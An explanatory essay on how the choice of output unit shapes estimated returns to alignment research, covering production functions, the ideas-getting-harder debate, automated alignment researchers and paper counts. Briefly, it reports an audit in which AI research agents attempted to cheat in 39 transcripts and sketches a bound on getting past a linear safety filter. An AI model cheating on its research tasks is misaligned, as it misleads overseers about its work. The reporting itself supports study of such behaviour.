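# Measuring the output of alignment research when estimating returns to effort

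## Effort, output and returns in alignment research

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Returns to effort are how much research output increases when effort increases. For example, one might estimate whether a laboratory gets twice as much alignment research when it doubles its alignment staff, or ten times as much when it assigns ten times as many AI agents to a problem. Economists have asked the same question about agriculture, medicine and computer chips, and they have an equation for it. Using the equation requires a number for output, but there is no agreed number for alignment research.

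### What the research produces

Alignment research produces papers, among other outputs. One from Anthropic, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

Other work produces a benchmark gain, meaning a higher score on a fixed test. One such score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures how well a strong model learns from a weaker teacher model. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 and AI agents reached 0.97.

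In an alignment audit, investigators look for harmful behaviour or hidden goals in a model, and the audit's output is whatever they find. In August 2026 Anthropic had a model read about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing research. The model flagged attempts to cheat in 39 of them.

Proofs are rarer, but a toy example shows how one works. Suppose a filter scores each request as a weighted sum of its features and blocks any request that scores above zero. If a harmful request scores 3 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 10, shifting each feature by less than 0.3 can't get it past the filter, because the score would fall by less than 10 × 0.3 = 3. The proof covers every change this small, including those no tester would have thought of, but it doesn't cover larger changes.

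Finally, the worth of some insights is a matter of judgment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says that he used to think about how hard it would be for humans alone to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, and that he now considers this the wrong question. He would aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. He argues that building this is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and that it would help with the remaining work. His argument didn't raise a score on any benchmark, but it is a contribution if it is sound and leads people to work on better things, which we can only assess by thinking it through.

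There is no obvious way to add these five things together. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people check it. They check some work by whether a number went up, and what he calls normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research they can rely on little except thinking, and he rates humanity's record there as much weaker. Alignment research includes all three kinds, which is a large part of why Anthropic describes measuring its success as "enormously challenging".

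### Average and marginal returns

Effort is the researcher hours, agent hours or money that people put into research. Output is whatever quantity they choose to count as the product. The average return is total output divided by total effort, while the marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of effort. Returns are constant if each added unit of effort yields the same gain as the one before, rising if it yields more, and diminishing if it yields less.

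The table gives invented figures for three research programmes that start equally well. Each cell shows the total findings so far, with the gain from the latest hundred hours in brackets.

| Agent-hours | Constant returns | Rising returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (+10) | 10 (+10) | 10 (+10) |
| 200 | 20 (+10) | 25 (+15) | 17 (+7) |
| 300 | 30 (+10) | 45 (+20) | 22 (+5) |
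| 400 | 40 (+10) | 70 (+25) | 25 (+3) |

After 400 hours, the programme with diminishing returns has averaged 6.25 findings per hundred hours, but the last hundred produced only three, and the trend is downward. A funder who used the average as a forecast would mistakenly expect about six findings from the next hundred hours. This mistake is easy to make with real research, because a report of a project's total output and total effort supports only an average. Estimating the marginal return requires knowing how output changed as effort increased.

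Diminishing returns alone are not a reason to stop, since three more findings may be well worth a hundred agent-hours if the findings are important and the hours are cheap.

### More effort over time and more effort at once

A total of 400 agent-hours could mean one agent working for 400 hours or 400 agents working for one hour each. The table doesn't distinguish between these cases, but returns can fall for different reasons in each.

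As research continues, the easy results may run out. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares this to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each fish is harder to catch than the last. But earlier discoveries also make later researchers more productive, an effect economists call standing on shoulders. For example, a good tool for looking inside a neural network would save the next researcher from building one. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. For computer chips, the first seems larger, since Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that keeping up Moore's Law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

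When many people work at once, they may repeat each other's work. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this stepping on toes. Their example is two researchers who independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing at the same time. The duplication can also be deliberate, as when firms race for a patent. Either way, adding researchers at a given moment lowers the average researcher's contribution.

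Suppose an organisation goes from 10 agents to 100 over a year and finds that output per agent has halved. The agents may be duplicating each other's work, or the easy problems may be gone. A better division of labour would recover some of the loss only in the first case. The organisation cannot tell which has happened from its yearly totals, because the number of agents and the stock of solved problems grew together. To find out, it would have to run teams of different sizes on the same problem from the same starting point.

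### The Jones production function

A research production function is an equation that gives the rate of research progress from current effort and past progress. The usual one comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied that a larger research effort would make the economy grow at a permanently higher percentage rate. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and he proposed a modified model. Its central equation is:

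rate of progress in A = θ × E^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of progress so far. For an economy this might be productivity, and for a chess program the efficiency of its code. For alignment research it is whichever output measure one has picked.
- E is effort at the present moment.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) governs the response to effort at one moment. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, duplication eats up part of the gain: at λ = 0.5 it takes four times the researchers to double the rate.
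- φ (phi) governs the influence of past progress. A positive φ means that standing on shoulders wins and new results come faster as A grows. A negative φ is the fishing pond.

We can use these parameters to compare working longer with working in parallel. Suppose λ is 0.5 and φ is 0. One agent working for 100 days makes 100 × θ of progress. A hundred agents working for one day make √100 × θ, or 10 × θ. Both use 100 agent-days, but the hundred agents make a tenth as much progress. They are faster, since one agent would need ten days to make the progress they make in one.

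Economists usually combine the two exponents into one returns parameter, r = λ/(1−φ). To see where it comes from, divide both sides of the equation by A. The left side becomes the proportional growth rate of A, and the right side becomes θ × E^λ / A^(1−φ). So 1−φ measures how quickly further proportional progress gets harder as A grows. (This is compatible with a positive φ. Results can arrive faster in absolute terms while each further 1% improvement gets harder to find.) Now let effort grow at a steady percentage rate. For A to grow steadily too, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow at the same rate, which requires

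λ × growth rate of E = (1−φ) × growth rate of A.

Rearranging gives r as the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. If r is 0.5, effort that grows by 10% a year eventually yields progress of about 5% a year. Equivalently, if φ is below 1, doubling a constant level of effort eventually multiplies A by 2^r, compared with what it would have been at the same date. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write β for 1−φ, so their λ/β is the same r.

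It is easy to confuse r with λ, and doing so can change whether returns to effort appear to be diminishing or increasing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an estimate from Erdil and colleagues that r is about 1.25 for software such as computer vision and computer chess, and splits it into a λ of 0.4 and a 1−φ of 0.32. With that λ, doubling the programmers today raises today's rate of progress by only about 32%, but with that r, a permanent doubling of effort eventually multiplies software efficiency by about 2.4. Two people could therefore correctly report sharply diminishing returns a week after the hiring and increasing returns decades later.

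None of this is an estimate for alignment research. Even for software, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the evidence on whether returns are high enough for runaway growth as inconclusive. Erdil and colleagues also warn that researchers may not know the right measure of A, especially when they cannot observe it directly and have to infer it through a model. Alignment research starts from a worse position, since their warning concerns productivity and efficiency, which economists have long measured.

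### Automated alignment researchers

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments with little human direction. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a team of nine from Claude Opus 4.6, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the PGR experiment. Each agent could write code and train small models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It also had a forum for reading and posting findings, a shared store of code, and a remote server that scored each set of predictions it submitted. An agent would form a hypothesis, often run a small test first, train a model based on the hypothesis, submit the results, and use the score and its own logs to decide what to try next. The humans chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. They did not prescribe the steps in between because they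 had found during development that a fixed workflow made the agents do worse.

The case for building such agents is mainly that they could speed up safety research. Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI systems greatly speed up the development of more capable AI, while making those systems safe still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce. Automated researchers might close the gap, since copying an agent is much quicker than training a scientist. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of AARs working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

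In the Jones equation, how well that suggestion works depends on λ. Going from one agent to a thousand multiplies the rate of progress by a thousand if λ is 1, but only by about 16 if λ is 0.4, as in the software example. There is some reason to expect a low λ here, because a thousand copies of one model have the same training and may well have the same ideas.

In their experiment, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of method and tracked how widely the team was spread across them. Agents that chose their own directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, even a vague one, the team stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. So the amount of duplication depends in part on how people organise the work,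 and a λ measured on a badly organised team will underestimate a better organised team's returns to effort. But both teams had nine agents, so the comparison can't be used to estimate λ. That would require running, say, three, nine and twenty-seven agents on the same problem and comparing their progress.

Effort, at least, is fairly easy to record for agents of this kind. The team with assigned directions used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. The cost of an agent-hour can change with prices, and Erdil and colleagues caution that doubling spending may not double the real input. The $18,000 covers only computing and model use, not the time people spent designing the task and checking the results. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing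 into a single measure of effort.

These difficulties with measuring effort are separate from the difficulty of measuring output, and varying both at once would make it impossible to tell them apart. Effort therefore stays fixed throughout, in agent-hours or dollars, and only the output measure varies. The same 800 hours can be recorded as one paper, a rise in PGR, or a method that experts consider important or trivial.

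## How the choice of unit changes the shape of returns

Suppose a team spends three equal blocks of effort on training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model fails on 40% of them at the start, 20% after the first block, 10% after the second and 5% after the third.

| Blocks of effort | Failure rate | Fall in percentage points | Proportional fall | Uses per failure | Gain in uses per failure |
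|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | | | 2.5 | |
| 1 | 20% | 20 | a half | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | a half | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 5% | 5 | a half | 20 | 10 |

The team's returns are diminishing when measured in percentage points, since each block brings half the gain of the one before. They are constant in proportional terms and rising in uses per failure, the average number of dangerous requests for each one the model gets wrong. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which measure is right, because each column can be calculated from any other, and they differ only in which steps count as equal.

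### A rule for rescaling

Rescaling a measure means replacing it with an order-preserving function of it, such as its logarithm or its square. Let f(E) be the output after effort E in the original unit, and let g be the increasing function that converts it to the new one. Output in the new unit is then g(f(E)). Its slope, by the chain rule, is g'(f)·f', and differentiating again gives

second derivative = g''(f)·(f')² + g'(f)·f''

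Returns are diminishing where this expression is negative, constant where it is zero and rising where it is positive. The second term has the same sign as f'' because g' is positive, so it carries over the shape of the original curve. The first term comes entirely from the curvature of the conversion g. If g curves upwards sharply enough, the first term outweighs the second and diminishing returns become rising ones.

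We can check the rule against the example. Let p be the failure rate and f = 1−p the share of requests the model handles correctly. If p halves with every block, then f' = cp and f'' = −c²p, where c = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Since f'' is negative, returns diminish. To convert to uses per failure, take g = 1/(1−f), which is 1/p. The first term of the rule is then 2c²/p and the second is −c²/p. Their sum, c²/p, is positive, so returns increase. If we take the logarithm of uses per failure, the two terms are c² and −c², which cancel, so returns are constant.

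An order-preserving conversion can turn any steadily rising curve into any other steadily rising curve. So if we know only that higher is better on a measure, we can't learn anything about returns from the shape of its curve.

Plateaus and declines in output show up whichever unit is used. The effort needed to reach a given level also stays the same, because rescaling output does not change the hours worked. If human researchers need 200 hours to bring the failure rate down to 10% and AI agents need 50, the agents need a quarter of the time however output is measured. A claim that the agents' next 50 hours will achieve as much as their last 50 is harder to defend, because "as much" depends on the unit.

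### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How much a measure can be rescaled depends on what its numbers mean. Numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order. An expert who sorts ten results from least to most important could number them from 1 to 10, or 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, without changing the meaning. Such a ranking can support a claim that later results were better than earlier ones, but not that the improvements are getting smaller.

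The choice of unit can change which method has the better average, even when converting between units preserves the ranking of individual results. Suppose one method has a failure rate of 10% on each of two models, while another has rates of 5% and 20%. The first has the better average failure rate, 10% against 12.5%. But in uses per failure, the first scores 10 on both models and the second scores 20 and 5, so the second has the better average, 12.5 against 10.

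On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. Celsius temperatures and chess ratings are examples. A 200-point gap in chess ratings implies the same expected result between two strong players as between two weak ones, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction. A permitted conversion g multiplies by a positive constant and adds any constant, so g'' is zero and converting units can't change the sign of the second derivative. It is therefore meaningful to say that each added hundred hours brings a smaller gain than the last.

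Percentage growth isn't meaningful on an interval scale. A score that goes from 10 to 20 to 30 grows by 100% and then by 50%. Adding 100 to every score turns the same progress into growth of 9% and then 8%. The returns parameter r compares the percentage growth of output with the percentage growth of effort, so it can't be estimated from output measured on an interval scale.

A ratio scale has a true zero, and its units can be changed only by multiplying by a constant, as when converting hours to minutes. Hours, dollars and counts of failures are all ratio scales, so they support statements about percentages, including statements about r.

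Requiring a ratio scale doesn't settle the opening example, because failure rate and uses per failure are both on ratio scales. Each supports claims about marginal returns, and the claims conflict. The type of scale limits what one can sensibly say about a quantity after choosing it, but doesn't determine which quantity to choose.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have had this argument about computer chips. In their study of Moore's Law, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the output of ideas divided by the number of researchers. They measure the output of ideas by the growth rate of transistors per chip, which held steady at about 35% a year. By this measure, output stayed constant while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so productivity fell by a factor of 18.

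Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that Bloom et al.'s calculation assumes each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, they find that research productivity rose 64,197-fold between 1971 and 2014. They get this figure by dividing the 1,155,546-fold increase in transistors added per year by the 18-fold increase in researchers. Both calculations use the same data on transistors and researchers. The historical curve can't be used to choose between the two assumptions, because a steady flow of ideas that each add a percentage produces the same curve as a fast-growing flow of ideas that each add a fixed number.

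Guzey and colleagues also dispute the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues' own adjustment for research unrelated to semiconductors cuts the 18-fold increase to eightfold, and Guzey and colleagues show that three further assumptions, about factors such as falling talent and ageing firms, could turn it into a halving. They present this as a hypothetical exercise and think it very unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. Still, these four contestable assumptions about effort change the answer by a factor of 36, while one assumption about the unit of output changes it by a factor of more than a million.

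US agricultural research had constant returns between 1980 and 2008 if growth in corn yields is measured in bushels, but diminishing returns if it is measured in percentages. *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, Clancy's review for the OECD, describes how research effort stayed roughly constant over that period while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Yields started at about 100 bushels per acre and ended at about 150, so their growth rate slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%.

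With other numbers, research productivity can fall when measured in one unit and rise when measured in the other. Guzey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which wheat yields start at 100 bushels per acre and their annual growth slows from 3% to 2% over forty years, with no change in the number of researchers. If an idea adds a percentage to yields, research productivity falls by 33%. If an idea adds bushels, research productivity rises by 80%, because 2% of the much larger final yield is 5.4 bushels a year, compared with 3 at the start.

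#### The change of unit in medicine

Bloom and colleagues used percentages for some outputs, but in medicine they counted years of life saved, reasoning that life expectancy tends to rise by steady amounts. By this measure, research productivity for heart disease and various cancers fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity would have fallen 1.9-fold if measured in percentages. They also argue for a third unit, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. In that unit, they find that productivity rose 1.2-fold.

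Their more general criticism is that if an analyst always chooses the unit that makes past progress look steady, output per year is constant by construction. Measured productivity then falls whenever the number of researchers rises, whatever they discover. Bloom and colleagues did not always choose units this way, since they measured growth in crop yields in percentages even though yields had risen in a straight line. But the mistake is easy to make with alignment research. If a laboratory's staff has grown and it plots its safety results on whichever axis gives a straight line, it will find falling productivity because of the staff numbers alone.

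#### What the two sides agree on

In a reply printed with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and colleagues grant that "there is no natural unit for ideas". They explain that they use exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards in countries like the United States. They say evidence of linear progress strengthens their case, because if it takes more and more research to add the same number of years of life, it must be even harder to add the same percentage.

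This is a good answer for medicine and corn. It doesn't show that chip research became less productive in every unit, since the number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously, but it doesn't need to if the claim is only that constant percentage growth takes increasing effort. Clancy finds considerable agreement on that claim, and also notes that none of the studies he reviews measured ideas themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether "ideas are getting harder to find" fairly describes the claim. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on the paper, accepted the result in the unit Bloom and colleagues had chosen and asked "why should that be the benchmark?"

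Economists can justify measuring national income by its percentage growth, because people have long cared about percentage growth in what they earn. An estimate of returns to alignment research would need a similar reason for its choice of unit, and the reason used for income doesn't apply.

Rescaling a measure is also different from changing what one counts. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that US firms obtain more patents per unit of research input than they used to, while firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in patents, has declined. No formula converts patents into growth, so this is a choice between two quantities. Guzey and colleagues give a starker example. US total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982,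 while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. An order-preserving rescaling can't turn a falling series into a rising one, so at least one of these is a poor measure of innovation over that decade.

### The case for additive growth

Growth theorists usually assume that total factor productivity grows exponentially, by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that it grows by a constant amount. He fitted both models to US data from 1947 to 1983 and used each to forecast the years from 1984 to 2019. The additive forecast was much closer. If we set productivity in 1947 to 1, it rose by about 0.0245 a year throughout, so we should expect its percentage growth to slow, as it did, because each equal gain is a smaller share of a larger total. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than those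 of the additive model.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeated the comparison with a Bayesian method that updates the weight on each model as its forecasts succeed or fail. For the United States, they began with a weight of 90% on exponential growth and ended with almost all the weight on additive growth. According to a critique cited by a commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, exponential growth fits longer-run trends better, and the additive model's recent advantage comes mostly from its treatment of errors. Jones and colleagues got the same result with several other treatments of errors, which partly answers the second objection for US data since 1890. The first objection is stronger, because Philippon himself finds that the yearly gains jumped around 1930 and, in older British data, at two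 earlier points, so growth is additive only within long historical periods.

Evidence can settle this dispute because both sides agree on what to measure, but it takes a lot of evidence. Philippon found that both models fitted the years up to 1983 equally well and differed only in their forecasts. Jones and colleagues calculate roughly that, with measurement noise of 1% and growth of 2% a year, the two forecasts take about ten years to differ by twice the noise, by which time the measure has risen about 20%. By the same calculation, a safety score with 5% noise would have to rise by about 42% before anyone could tell a straight line from an exponential curve, and most research projects supply only a few noisy points.

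However, the evidence doesn't show which unit to use, and Philippon has this problem with his own data. Economists can express productivity as a multiplier on all of production or on labour alone. In the standard model, the labour multiplier is the production multiplier raised to the power 1/(1−α), where α is capital's share of income. With α at 0.3, the value in one of his datasets, the power is about 1.43. If the production multiplier rises in a straight line, the labour multiplier curves upwards, and if the labour multiplier rises in a straight line, the production multiplier rises more and more slowly. Philippon finds two descriptions of US growth about equally plausible. One uses the production multiplier and counts better education as part of productivity, and the other uses the labour multiplier and leaves education out. He sees no clear statistical reason to prefer either and uses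 the first because it is more practical.

Additive growth also leaves open how research turns into progress. Jones and colleagues concede that their model does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. When the number of researchers grows but yearly gains stay the same, the gain per researcher falls, even in the additive unit.

### How r depends on the unit

Raising a measure to a power, as Philippon does, has a simple effect on the returns parameter. In the Jones production function, the rate of progress in A is θ × E^λ × A^φ, and r = λ/(1−φ). Suppose one analyst measures progress as A and another as B = A^k, where k is positive. By the chain rule,

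rate of progress in B = k × A^(k−1) × rate of progress in A = kθ × E^λ × A^(φ+k−1).

To write this in terms of B alone, replace A with B^(1/k):

rate of progress in B = kθ × E^λ × B^(1−(1−φ)/k).

This has the same form as the original equation. The exponent on effort is still λ, but (1−φ)/k replaces 1−φ. So the returns parameter for B is λ divided by (1−φ)/k, which is k times r.

For example, let λ and φ both be 0.5, so that r is 1 for A. If we square the measure, the new 1−φ is 0.25 and r is 2. If we take its square root, the new 1−φ is 1 and r is 0.5. When effort grows by 10% a year, A eventually grows by about 10% a year, its square by about 20% and its square root by about 5%, although all three measure the same research. Taking the logarithm has a more drastic effect. If A grows at a steady rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the logarithm's percentage growth keeps falling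 and the apparent r falls towards zero.

A team can square its measure without intending to. Suppose a developer passes every request through two filters, each of which misses one dangerous request in ten. If the filters fail independently, both miss the same request one time in a hundred. Uses per failure are then 10 for a single filter and 100 for the pair, and in general the figure for the pair is the square of the figure for one. A team that reports results for the pair will find an r twice as high as a team that reports results for a single filter, even if both teams made the same improvements.

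Unlike r, λ did not change in the derivation. At any given moment, doubling the number of agents multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, whether one measures progress as A, A² or the logarithm of A. So one could estimate how much parallel agents duplicate each other's work without first settling on a unit of alignment, as long as the measure ranks better work above worse. A trial to estimate this would have to be short, because teams of different sizes soon reach different levels of progress, and comparing their gains then depends on the unit again.

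### Does alignment research have a preferred unit?

In research on AI capabilities, people do treat one value of r as special. Let A be software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, and suppose that AI agents do all the research. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents. Research effort is therefore proportional to A × C, where C is the stock of chips, and the production function becomes

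rate of progress in A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ).

Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ+φ is above 1, or equivalently r is above 1, this rate keeps rising even with no new chips. If r is below 1, it fades unless someone adds chips.

Squaring the measure does not change the prediction here. For B = A², the returns parameter r doubles, but the number of agents is now proportional to the square root of B, so growth accelerates only if r is above 2. The threshold r = 1 has meaning when A is measured by the labour it supplies, because progress in software turns into research labour at a definite rate.

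This suggests that no value of r for alignment research is privileged over the values from other units, because r depends on the unit used to measure output. In capabilities research, the unit is fixed because A multiplies research labour, but alignment output has no comparable feedback.

The dependence on the unit follows algebraically from the production function, so it holds wherever that function does. Feedback, however, fixes the unit only for some kinds of progress, even in capabilities research. It does so for efficiency gains, since halving the computing each agent needs doubles the number of agents. It does so less clearly for improvements that make each agent more capable, because treating those as extra labour requires knowing how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Guzey and colleagues raise the same difficulty about people when they ask whether 100 mediocre researchers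 can do as well as one superstar. And if experiments also need chips, running more agents does not supply them.

Some alignment output feeds back into later research, but much of it doesn't. Philippon illustrates the difference with a microscope that helps researchers discover new molecules, which in turn improve people's health. To get exponential growth, the molecules would have to help build the next microscope. Much alignment output resembles the molecules. A model that refuses more dangerous requests protects the public, but it doesn't give the laboratory any more researchers. A tool for inspecting neural networks does make later research easier, but φ already covers that benefit, so also treating it as extra labour would count it twice.

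#### Safer agents as extra labour

A better counterexample is a laboratory where AI agents do research, because making them more trustworthy may let the laboratory use more of them. If ten people deal with the agents' faulty results and each can handle five a day, the laboratory can cope with 50 faulty results a day. It can then use 500 results a day if 10% are faulty and 1,000 if 5% are faulty, so halving the failure rate doubles the usable research labour. In this laboratory, uses per failure multiply labour just as software efficiency does, and r = 1 marks the same boundary between growth that accelerates and growth that fades.

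So alignment output can have comparable feedback, but only under rather special conditions. Faulty results must come to people's attention without anyone checking the rest, because if people have to check every result, a lower failure rate barely reduces their work. The feedback also stops once the laboratory runs short of chips rather than people. Managers may keep agents away from a task until some test satisfies them and then hand over all of it, and no single exponent describes such a step in trust. Only the agents' reliability at research contributes to the feedback, so progress on refusing dangerous requests, as in the opening example, would add nothing. Even where safer agents add labour, the laboratory might use it for capabilities.

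The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that no value of r is special for alignment research in general. However, a value could be special for a particular laboratory and kind of reliability, if someone measured how much extra research labour each improvement made available.

#### Decisions that fix a unit

People measure returns to make a decision, and that decision determines which unit to use. The failure rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% illustrate how.

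Suppose a company expects 10,000 dangerous requests a month, and every failure costs it the same amount. Successive blocks of research cut its monthly failures from 4,000 to 2,000, 1,000 and then 500. Each block saves half as much as the one before, so the company's returns are diminishing. A second company uses the same research but will tolerate no more than 100 failures a month, and it wants to serve as many people as it can within that limit. The number of dangerous requests it can accept each month rises from 250 to 500, 1,000 and then 2,000, so its returns are rising.

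A third organisation expects only 20 dangerous requests, but a single failure would be ruinous. If failures are independent, its chance of having none is (1−p)^20. This chance is almost zero at the start, then about 1%, 12% and 36%, so each gain is larger than the last. If the failure rate kept halving, the chance would rise by 24 percentage points to 60%, then by only 17 to 78%, so returns would have begun to diminish.

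Each organisation can correctly value the next block of research and compare that value with the cost without using r. A decision makes gains comparable with one another, as on an interval scale, but it doesn't always provide a true zero. The first company could measure its savings from the original 40% failure rate or from the rate of some competitor's model. That choice would change the percentage growth of its savings but not the value of the next block. An estimate of returns has to be tied to a particular decision before its shape means anything, though which decision should matter for alignment research is a further question.

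## Counting papers

Papers are the easiest research output to count. A raw count gives each paper one point. A citation-weighted count gives a paper one point for every later paper that cites it. A count above a quality bar includes only papers that pass some test, such as acceptance at a conference. A count of distinct ideas gives each idea one point, no matter how many papers report it.

Suppose a team writes ten papers. Four report the same method, and a conference accepts six. Other researchers cite one paper 90 times and the other nine 30 times in total. The team's output is 10 papers, 120 citations, 6 acceptances or 7 ideas. Another team's ten papers might contain only two ideas, so which team produced more can depend on what is counted.

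### Why raw counts give constant returns

If an AI agent needs 20 hours to write a paper, 2,000 agent-hours yield 100 papers and 20,000 yield 1,000. In the Jones production function, this means λ is 1 and φ is 0, so r is 1. This result follows from the fixed time per paper, so it holds whether the thousandth paper is a discovery or a near copy of the first. Agents in one August 2026 experiment left 1,601 write-ups of their methods, and a larger budget would presumably have produced proportionally more.

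Human scientists have a similar record. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author changed very little through the 20th century and has risen slightly since, so most of the growth in papers came from growth in the number of authors. This is consistent with the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found because, as Clancy points out, each paper may now contribute less than it used to.

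The total value of N papers is N × v, where v is their average value. Constant returns in papers imply constant returns in value only if v does not change as N grows. If v falls by about 0.5% for every 1% increase in N, total value grows as the square root of N, so ten times as many papers are worth only 3.2 times as much.

### How many AI safety papers are there?

Paper counts are easy to produce, they have a true zero, and two people who count the same list will get the same number. For example, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety papers, including 9 from 2019, 101 from 2023, 370 from 2024 and 999 from 2026, a figure that excludes that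 year's NeurIPS. Anyone who disagrees with a classification can check the model's published reasoning for that paper.

Such a count is also a good way to find neglected topics. The conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but only nine on control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned.

Agreeing on which papers belong on the list is harder. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts papers on "responsible AI", a broader category that includes fairness, and finds 992 at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024. That count grew by 29%, while the LessWrong count grew by 266% over the same year. If effort had doubled that year, the narrower LessWrong count would suggest rising returns, while the broader count would suggest diminishing returns.

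The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts much more broadly. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023. ETO includes work on robustness, explainability and bias, but usually leaves out research agendas and is less likely to include papers that mainly reframe a problem, so Carlsmith's argument about which AI to build first might well not qualify. The LessWrong count would miss it because that count leaves out blog posts, reports and preprints, which its authors consider a large part of safety work.

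Estimating returns also requires matching papers to the people who wrote them. In the LessWrong count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 were linked to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. The total number of safety papers grew 111-fold, while the number of linked papers grew 30-fold. An analyst who divided the total by the budgets of the dedicated organisations would credit them with other people's work and overstate the growth in papers per dollar almost fourfold.

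### AI-written papers

Language models have made papers easier to write. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025) estimates that researchers who adopt them post 36% more manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. The increase is 53% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. Some of the additional papers may contain good research that people previously had no time to write up. But a raw count would record the whole increase as more research, including any part that came from splitting the same work into more papers.

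We don't know how much of this research AI systems did themselves. Liang et al. (2025) estimate that language models had modified text in up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers by September 2024. These figures would include a paper whose author only asked a model to tidy up the introduction. There is some evidence of full automation. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) cites entirely AI-generated papers that scored well enough for a conference workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

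Publishers are already struggling with the volume. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) cites a report that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch, while the writing has got worse. arXiv stopped taking unpublished review papers in computer science, though Elazar and Antoniak question the assumptions behind the focus on reviews. arXiv now also suspends authors for a year if they post unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist. This rule catches careless authors, but it wouldn't stop a paper that has real references and nothing new to report.

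*Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (GRADE Working Group, 2026) describes a study by Spick and colleagues of publications based on 36 major health datasets. They projected pre-2023 trends forward and compared them with what researchers actually published. The concern is a surge of formulaic papers, possibly AI-assisted, that report similar analyses of open data. Alignment papers would be easy to mass-produce in the same way. An agent could run one experiment on every combination of 20 models and 50 benchmarks and write 1,000 papers about a single idea.

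### Two hundred ideas

Suppose there are 200 possible ideas in a field and each paper reports one of them at random. Any given paper misses a particular idea with probability 199/200, so n papers all miss it with probability (199/200)^n. The expected number of ideas covered is therefore

200 × (1 − (199/200)^n).

| Papers | Distinct ideas | Chance that the next paper has a new idea |
|---|---|---|
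| 100 | 79 | 61% |
| 200 | 127 | 37% |
| 400 | 173 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 199 | 0.7% |

A tenfold increase in papers, from 100 to 1,000, yields only about 2.5 times as many ideas. If each paper costs the same, returns measured in ideas diminish steeply even though returns measured in papers are constant.

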